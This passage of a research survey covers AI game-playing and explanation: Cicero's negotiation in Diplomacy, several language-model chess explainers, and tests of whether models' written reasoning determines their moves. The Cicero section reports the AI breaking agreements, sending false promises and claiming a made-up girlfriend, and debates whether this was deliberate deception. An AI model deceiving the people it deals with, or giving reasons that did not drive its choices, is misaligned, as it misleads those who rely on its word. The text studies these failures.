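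No rule required Cicero to tell England about the change. The filter against revealing too much might have blocked a warning, since England could have used it to defend itself. The planner also didn't account for how a broken promise would affect England's trust in later turns.

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy programs that prevent broken promises by negotiating joint plans as formal, binding contracts. But a program that negotiates only in this way can't discuss anything the contracts don't cover, and human players normally can't make binding agreements with one another.

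### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. They based its messages on the moves it intended to make that turn. When training the model that labelled messages with moves, they also left out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deception by AI systems, disputes this description and accuses Cicero of premeditated deception, broken deals and outright lies. In one example, Cicero played France and made a commitment that, according to the survey, it never intended to keep. In another, it attacked Russia despite an agreement and then gave a reason for the attack. It also told a player that it had a girlfriend.

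The examples show that Cicero sent false messages and broke agreements, but not that it planned to deceive. A promise could be false from the start without such a plan because the language model sometimes contradicted the intent, and the filter meant to catch these messages caught only 13 of 20 in testing. Promises about later turns were also unreliable, because the planner chose moves only for the current turn. The intent did include some later moves, but these came from a model that imitated people. When Italy asked Cicero to help with the attack on Turkey the following year, Cicero replied that it was happy to help, although the planner had not chosen any moves for that year. The girlfriend Cicero mentioned probably came from imitation too. Brown and colleagues had noticed that the language model invented details of a personal life, and blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce these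 and similar false claims.

To tell whether a promise was insincere, a researcher would need the intent Cicero recorded when it sent the message. The result for the player who relied on the promise was the same whether or not it was insincere.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero and people broke their commitments. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that at least one opponent was a program. The players entered their planned moves before each negotiation, and marked their own lies and any messages they received that they thought were lies. A program extracted the promised or suggested moves from the messages and compared them with the final orders. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that had not been in their original plan.

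| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, which somewhat supports its designers' claim. But only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it missed others. It also checked only particular moves, so it could not detect a player who agreed to an alliance and then betrayed it. A broken commitment isn't necessarily a lie. One person agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful and then moved there.

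People nevertheless suspected Cicero more often, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. These suspicions are weak evidence of lying, since players correctly identified only five of the 45 lies that people told one another. People agreed in 45% of survey responses that human players had communicated transparently, but in only 17% that the AI players had. People also lied more to Cicero. They marked about 5% of their own messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of those to other people.

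Mistrust may also explain some of Cicero's weakness at persuasion. By the end of a game, players could identify Cicero fairly reliably, so they may have ignored suggestions they would have accepted from a person. The study can't separate this effect from the quality of Cicero's arguments.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so its copies would have won about 14 games in total if all players had been equally good. It also averaged more supply centres than people playing the same power, for all seven powers. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that it won mainly through strategy. To test this, they ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three could send messages and four could not. Sending proper messages instead of random ones from old games gained at most 0.2 supply centres on average, which could have been due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia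 gained 2.8 supply centres.

Copies of Cicero may have had little to gain from talking to one another, but there is some evidence that talking to people helped. Brown and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders in the league games with those it would have given before any conversation, counting how often one player supported a move that another actually made. This happened 2.6 times per game with the final orders, 2.1 times with the earlier ones, and 3.5 times for the human players.

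### Language models without a separate planner

Later researchers tested general-purpose language models with no special training for Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model, Devstral-Small. When the players could not talk, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When they could negotiate, its lead was 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance. The paper suggests that o3 did better without negotiated obligations to limit it. This is possible, but a clear lead in one setting and an uncertain lead in the other is weak evidence that negotiation reduced o3's lead.

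*Digital Player* (2025) tested language models in a strategy game and in separate bargaining and deception tasks. In the most notable bargaining result, GPT-4 scored 86.4 when buying from a model called Mistral. Such scores show which model got the better deal, but not whether the reasons a model gave for its offers were its actual reasons.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) instead tried to help players recognise deceptive proposals in Diplomacy. It compared a method based on reinforcement learning with a language model that read the messages. In one version of the comparison, researchers checked the moves stated in a message against the player's predicted orders. A similar check could warn a player that Cicero was about to break a promise, but it could not show whether Cicero's stated reason for a move was the real one.

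## Language models that explain chess moves

The reasons in Cicero's messages were hard to check because no program reliably finds the best move in Diplomacy. Chess engines find the best move in chess reliably enough that researchers can compare much of what a language model writes about a move with an engine's analysis.

The first such programs wrote commentary. In 2018, Harsh Jhamtani and colleagues trained one on comments that players had posted on an online forum. A program trained this way learns what people tend to write about a move, which may sound plausible but be wrong. Later researchers therefore also supplied chess analysis, and *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes two of these methods. In 2022, Andrew Lee and colleagues gave their program a chess engine's evaluation of the move and its suggested lines. In 2025, Jaechang Kim and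 colleagues used probes to rank 21 concepts in the network of Leela Chess Zero and gave their program the top five. Researchers usually scored commentary by how closely its wording matched human comments, or asked a language model to judge it, but neither score measures whether the commentary would help anyone play better.

### Putting an engine's plan into words

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) tested whether a reader could play an engine's moves from a written description of its plan. They used the engine Stockfish to build a small tree of moves for each of a set of puzzles from the website Lichess. The tree contains Stockfish's best move for the player, the opponent's three best replies, and the best answer to each reply, and continues this way to the end of the puzzle.

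In one puzzle, Black is in check from a rook on d6 and has to capture it with the king. The rest of the tree is short:

| White's reply | Black's answer |
|---|---|
| The queen takes Black's queen on b6. | The a-pawn recaptures. |
| The bishop takes the knight on c6. | The queen takes White's queen on b7. |
| The knight gives check on e8. | A rook takes the knight. |

A language model then received the position and the tree, with instructions to write a short description another player could follow. OpenAI's o3 got all seven moves right but wrote that the king captures a knight on d6, when the piece there is a rook.

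To test a description, Cui and colleagues gave it to a player and checked how well the player did against several replies. A player who has understood only the main line will do well if the opponent follows it, but may be lost after any other move. At each of the opponent's turns, the test therefore tries up to three replies, gets the player's answer to each, and continues with the one the player handled worst. Stockfish evaluates the final position, and a formula converts the result into a chance of winning:

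score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.00368c</sup>)

Here c is the player's advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. An advantage of one pawn gives a score of 0.59, and five pawns give 0.86.

When o3 was also the player, it scored as follows on 100 puzzles:

| What o3 received besides the position | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 |
| A list of concepts, such as "fork" | 0.611 |
| o3's description of the tree | 0.813 |
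| The same description after up to three rounds of revision | 0.851 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 |
| Stockfish playing instead of o3 | 0.877 |

The description gave o3 most of the benefit of the tree, while the concepts did not help. A player who knows that a puzzle involves a fork still has to find out which piece makes the fork and where. Writing the concepts out in sentences did not solve this problem. When o3 had to describe the plan from the concepts alone, it recommended a capture with Black's queen, although the only legal capture was with the king. The same problem affects any method that explains a move only by naming concepts, even if researchers extracted those concepts from a neural network.

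The scores also depend on the reader, so a low score can result from either a weak reader or a bad description. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.195 without help and 0.580 with o3's descriptions. In xiangqi, or Chinese chess, o3 scored 0.083 alone and 0.453 with the tree, while perfect play scored 0.651. A player who followed the tree should have come close to perfect play, so Cui and colleagues suggest that o3 treated it as a hint.

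A high score shows that the description conveyed Stockfish's moves, but not that the reasons it gave were Stockfish's. The tree contained only moves, so o3's comment that Black had "neutralised the attack" was its own interpretation.

### Advice for 30 students

Cui and colleagues also tested descriptions on 30 university students, using 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. Each student solved ten puzzles without advice, ten with the book's solution, and ten with a description by o3. Cui and colleagues scored the students' moves against either three replies or only the best one.

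| Player and advice | Three replies tested | One reply tested |
|---|---|---|
| Students, no advice | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Students, book's solution | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| Students, o3's description | 0.513 | 0.604 |
| o3, no advice | 0.387 | 0.480 |
| o3, book's solution | 0.588 | 0.646 |
| o3, o3's description | 0.619 | 0.722 |
| Best possible | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of advice helped the students. The book's solutions worked better when the test included three replies, and o3's descriptions worked better when it included one, which is surprising because o3's descriptions covered more replies. For one puzzle, the book explains in a sentence that White can give up the queen because a knight fork will win it back. o3 lists what to do against three replies, and also mistakes a black knight for a pawn. A student who understands the fork may be able to work out how to answer the other replies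 without having to keep track of a list.

The students' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.125, so the differences of 0.018 and 0.031 between the two kinds of advice may be due to chance. The improvements over no advice, between 0.08 and 0.15, are more convincing. o3 did better with its own descriptions in both tests, so researchers can't rely on a language model in place of human readers to find out which advice is better.

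The students could read the advice while they played, so the study doesn't show that they learned anything they could use in the next puzzle. Michie's teaching test would require evidence of that learning.

### Motifs that hold on other boards

Press and Golubev wanted explanations that identify a general feature of a position. They treat an explanation as contrastive, so it must identify what becomes true after the best move but not after a weaker one. They call such a feature a motif and write it as a short computer function that returns true or false for any position. A program can then test the motif on positions the language model has never seen.

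For each of 100 positions from master games, Stockfish played out many lines and sorted the results into three groups:

- **Positives** come from lines that begin with the best move and keep its advantage.
- **Negatives** come from lines that begin with the weaker move.
- **Nearby negatives** also begin with the best move, but the player with the advantage later makes a weaker move and loses it.

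The language model receives four positive and four negative positions and proposes motifs. The test applies each motif to eight new positions from each group and calculates the share the motif classifies correctly. The motif's score is the lowest of the three shares.

In one example, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the weaker move is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true of the positives and false of the negatives, so it seems to explain the difference. But the pawn is still on d6 in a nearby negative, where the advantage has gone. If this happened in seven of the eight nearby negatives, the calculation would be:

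| Group | Correct answer | Motif's answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positives | True | True for all 8 | 100% |
| 8 negatives | False | False for all 8 | 100% |
| 8 nearby negatives | False | True for 7, false for 1 | 12.5% |

The motif would score 12.5%. Press and Golubev call a motif like this brittle because it describes a detail that happens to separate the first two groups.

When asked directly for motifs, leading language models produced many brittle ones, even though the instructions called for general ideas. One motif from Anthropic's Opus 5 was that each side has a queen and at least one rook. One from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was that White's bishops stand on c1 and g2. Both motifs fitted the examples but scored zero.

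### How BinProp finds motifs

BinProp, Press and Golubev's own method, collects general motifs before it tries to explain any particular move. It uses 100,000 positions in which the player to move is ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns and 100,000 in which that player is behind by the same amount. It then repeats these steps 100 times:

1. A language model proposes a motif, f.
2. A program measures how much more often f is true in winning positions than in losing ones:

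   Δ(f) = P(f is true | winning) − P(f is true | losing)

3. The program rejects f if Δ(f) is 0.01 or less.
4. It also checks whether f overlaps with a motif it already has. If more than 70% of the winning positions that satisfy f also satisfy an older motif, the program keeps only the one with the larger Δ.
5. If the program rejects f, it tells the language model why.

For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so Δ is 0.615 − 0.055 = 0.56.

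To explain a move, BinProp checks each motif against the positive and negative examples. The motif's fit is the share of positives where it is true or the share of negatives where it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp ranks the motifs by Δ(f) × fit(f), selects the top three and has a language model put them into English. This formula can favour a generally useful motif over one that suits the move better. For example, the material motif would score 0.28 with a fit of 0.5, while a motif with a Δ of 0.10 would score 0.10 even if it fitted every example.

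BinProp improved the average score of every model:

| Language model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% |

BinProp also improved all eight models' scores in Go, but the chess scores are still low. Guessing independently at random for each position would average about 35% on this test, because random guesses rarely get a whole group wrong. A motif often gives nearly all the positions in a group the same answer because they resemble one another, so it can get the whole group wrong. BinProp's motifs failed whole groups less often than those from direct prompting, but they still often failed to separate all three groups.

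Press and Golubev compared BinProp with Kim's concept-based commentary, using Fable 5 for both. The commentary scored 5.1%. The comparison may favour BinProp because a language model first had to turn the commentary into code, and a comment scored zero if none of the code passed two checks of its meaning.

Some of the best-scoring motifs would make poor explanations. Fable 5 combined several ideas in 19 of its 20 motifs. One motif can apply because of a profitable capture, pressure on a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. A player told that it applies would still have to find out which of the four is present.

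Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from BinProp and direct prompting without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. The players often disagreed. On questions where everyone who saw them made the same choice, they preferred BinProp's explanation 74.6% of the time, but the confidence interval for this figure also included 50%.

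BinProp's comparisons resemble those in the backgammon program QBKG, which explained a move by listing the largest differences in its evaluation. QBKG used the same numbers to choose the move, whereas Stockfish did not use BinProp's motifs to choose its move. Press and Golubev acknowledge that their test does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning, so a motif could score 100% even if Stockfish never calculated it.

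### QUEEN, a chess network with a language model

An explanation is closer to the decision if the same program produces both. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces such a program, QUEEN, which joins a Leela Chess Zero network to SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model. Extra layers between the two let the language model use the chess network's activity as it writes. QUEEN writes an analysis, then gives its move, the line of play it expects, other promising moves and an evaluation.

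To teach the language model to read the chess network, Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connecting layers on questions whose answers a program could compute, such as which pieces stand on the g-file. The hardest questions concerned captures, checks and attacks after up to eight more moves, and the model answered 96% of these correctly. It then learned the format of an explanation from about 8,600 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

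After this, QUEEN improved by training on explanations that a program had merged from its own analyses. Each of seven rounds used about 400,000 starting positions and followed these steps:

1. QUEEN names three promising moves in a position. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish replaces the worst one.
2. QUEEN explains the position after each move. If one of these explanations recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position.
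3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the original position. Its instructions forbid it to add any chess content.
4. Stockfish compares the new line of play with QUEEN's original line at the point where they first differ. The researchers discard the new explanation if its move there is worse or illegal.
5. QUEEN trains on the explanations that remain.

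The merging step works like minimax. Suppose the positions after the three moves are worth −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns to the opponent. The first move leaves the opponent worst off, so the merged explanation has to recommend it and use the other two explanations to show why the other moves are worse. After training, QUEEN can produce this kind of analysis from the original position alone, much as AlphaZero's network learns to predict the result of its own search.

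### Strong moves and weak concepts

Bhaskar and colleagues compared QUEEN with two much larger language models. The last three rows of the table are ratings from 1 to 5 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measure | QUEEN | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated playing strength on the Lichess scale | 2697 | 2201 | 2071 |
| First move not a mistake, tactical puzzles | 91.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Whole line without a mistake, tactical puzzles | 68.8% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
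| Whole line without a mistake, ordinary positions | 66.6% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Soundness of the moves and lines discussed | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.51 |
| Accuracy of the concepts | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 |
| Fluency | 4.45 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same scale, so QUEEN plays at about that level. Its rating is a rough estimate from 32 games, but its lead over the other two models is large. Its advantage in complete lines is much smaller, and the two-point lead over Gemini on 1,000 puzzles could be due to chance. About a third of QUEEN's lines contained a mistake, which the researchers defined as a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points. The comparison also leaves out newer models, which may play better.

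QUEEN's low score for concepts is its most serious weakness as an explainer. On the judge's scale, a 3 means the explanation is generally correct but has serious errors about patterns and themes, and a 2 means most of its concepts are wrong. In one printed example, QUEEN's explanation describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

The training method partly explains this weakness. Stockfish checks the moves in a merged explanation but not the words around them. If QUEEN calls a good move a fork when it attacks only one piece, the explanation can pass the check and be used for training in the next round. Qwen3.8-27B cannot correct the mistake because it relies on the explanations it receives. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that these errors can carry over between rounds.

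GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of judge because it had written QUEEN's first training examples and was also rating its own explanations, which got the highest score for concepts. If it preferred its own style, it might have favoured QUEEN too, so this bias does not obviously explain QUEEN's low score. But the o3 results in Cui's study show that language models and people can benefit from different explanations, and Bhaskar and colleagues report no test with chess players.

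They also built a version that did not learn from GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations. Its first examples came from templates that described up to three of the largest changes in a handcrafted evaluation, much as QBKG had done. After three rounds of self-improvement, this version was rated 2497 and QUEEN was rated 2346. GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations were not necessary for strong play, although Qwen3.8-27B still merged the explanations in each round.

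QUEEN might have learned to copy the chess network's preferred move and then generate a reason for it. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, and QUEEN chose a different move from the network in 54% of them. This makes simple copying unlikely, but it does not show that the written analysis led to the move, because QUEEN could select a different move before writing anything.

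Every example in the final stages of training used the same request to analyse the position, so these stages did not train QUEEN to answer objections. A player who prefers another move could enter the position that results from it and read a new analysis, but would have to compare the two explanations without QUEEN's help.

### Verbalization debt

QUEEN plays worse than the chess network inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of expressing the network's knowledge in language, and call it a form of "verbalization debt". The term comes from *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which defines it as the gap in performance between a language model that receives an engine's internal state and one that receives only a text summary.

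To measure this gap, they trained two versions of a program called LLAMIA. Both could consult a Leela network and receive its top moves as text, each with a probability and an evaluation. One version also received the network's internal activity, converted into 32 vectors that the language model could process like words.

| Task | Text only | Text and internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a person's move | 45% correct | 53% correct |
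| Ranking puzzles by difficulty (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Ranking puzzles by how interesting people find them (correlation) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Commentary on whole games (score from a language model) | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The gap was smallest for predicting moves, where a list of good moves is already useful, and much larger for judging how interesting a puzzle is. The improvement came from the content of the vectors, since shuffling them removed most of it. Twelve skilled players compared commentary from the two versions, and 72.2% of their 180 judgements favoured the version with the internal state. They rated it 1.7 points higher for insight and 1.1 points higher for accuracy.

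Harini and colleagues conclude that text is a structural bottleneck, but they tested only a short summary. A fuller one, such as the tree of replies that Cui and colleagues used, might have narrowed the gap. In LLAMIA, information is lost when the chess network's knowledge is passed to the language model as text. QUEEN receives the internal activity directly, so any such loss must come later, when it turns that activity into an analysis and a move. QUEEN's weaker play might also have other causes, such as too little training.

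The internal state may improve the commentary, but it also makes false reasons harder to detect, because a reader cannot check a sentence against 32 vectors the way they can check it against a list of moves and evaluations.

### Did the written reasoning choose the move?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, including lines such as "if I play here, my opponent will block there". In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these lines decide the move. They used four-in-a-row, in which players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. They chose it over chess partly because models are less likely to have memorised it.

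They held a tournament between 27 models and analysed 9,696 pieces of reasoning from the 14 models whose full reasoning was available. The others, including GPT-5, provided only summaries. A language model extracted each move the player had considered and arranged the moves in a tree. On average, the models looked at most 1.8 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. An earlier study had estimated four to six for people playing the same game.

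Chen and colleagues then looked for the rule that best predicted the chosen move from the tree. They gave each position a value, h, based on patterns such as three in a row, and combined it with the values of later positions. When it is the opponent's turn, the value of a position is

V = (1 − γ) × h + γ × (the lowest V after any of the opponent's replies in the tree)

When it is the player's own turn, the formula uses the highest V instead. If γ is 1, the rule is minimax. If γ is 0, the rule is "myopic" and ignores everything after the player's next move. The following invented case shows the difference:

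| Move | Value just after the move | Value after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −3 |
| B | +2 | +1 |

Minimax chooses B because the opponent has a strong reply to A, while the myopic rule chooses A. With γ at 0.1, A is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−3) = 4.2 and B is worth 1.9, so A still scores much higher.

The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. When minimax and the myopic rule disagreed and one of them predicted the model's move, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. The models had often written down the opponent's replies but chose moves as if they had not. The earlier study had found that looking ahead was the better predictor of people's moves in the same game.

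This result shows only that the reasoning and the moves fit a certain pattern, so Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of the reasoning and had three of the models choose again. This is the deletion test of faithfulness, applied to whole paragraphs instead of words.

| What the researchers deleted | How often the move changed in each model |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
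| The final decision and everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The final decision and the deeper lines after the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

The reasoning affected the models' choice of move, since deleting the discussion of the chosen move often led them to choose a different one. But deleting only the deeper lines had little effect. Restoring those lines as well lowered the rate of changed moves by at most 2.1 percentage points. The models' reasoning was therefore partly faithful, because their choice depended on the move it named and its first assessment, but little on the longer lines that followed.

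The deletion test may underestimate how much the deeper lines influence the chosen move. A model could work out a long line and then write a favourable assessment of the line's first move. If the researchers deleted the line but kept the assessment, the model would probably still choose the same move, even though the line had shaped the assessment. The test shows which text a model needs when it makes its final choice, but can miss what influenced that text.

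Chen and colleagues studied only one game, and their models included older ones such as DeepSeek-R1, so newer models may make more use of the lines they write. Their result still suggests that the tests of QUEEN are limited, because Stockfish can confirm that a line in QUEEN's analysis is sound but not that the line influenced QUEEN's choice. Because QUEEN writes its analysis before its move, researchers could delete or change a line and check whether QUEEN still recommends the same move.
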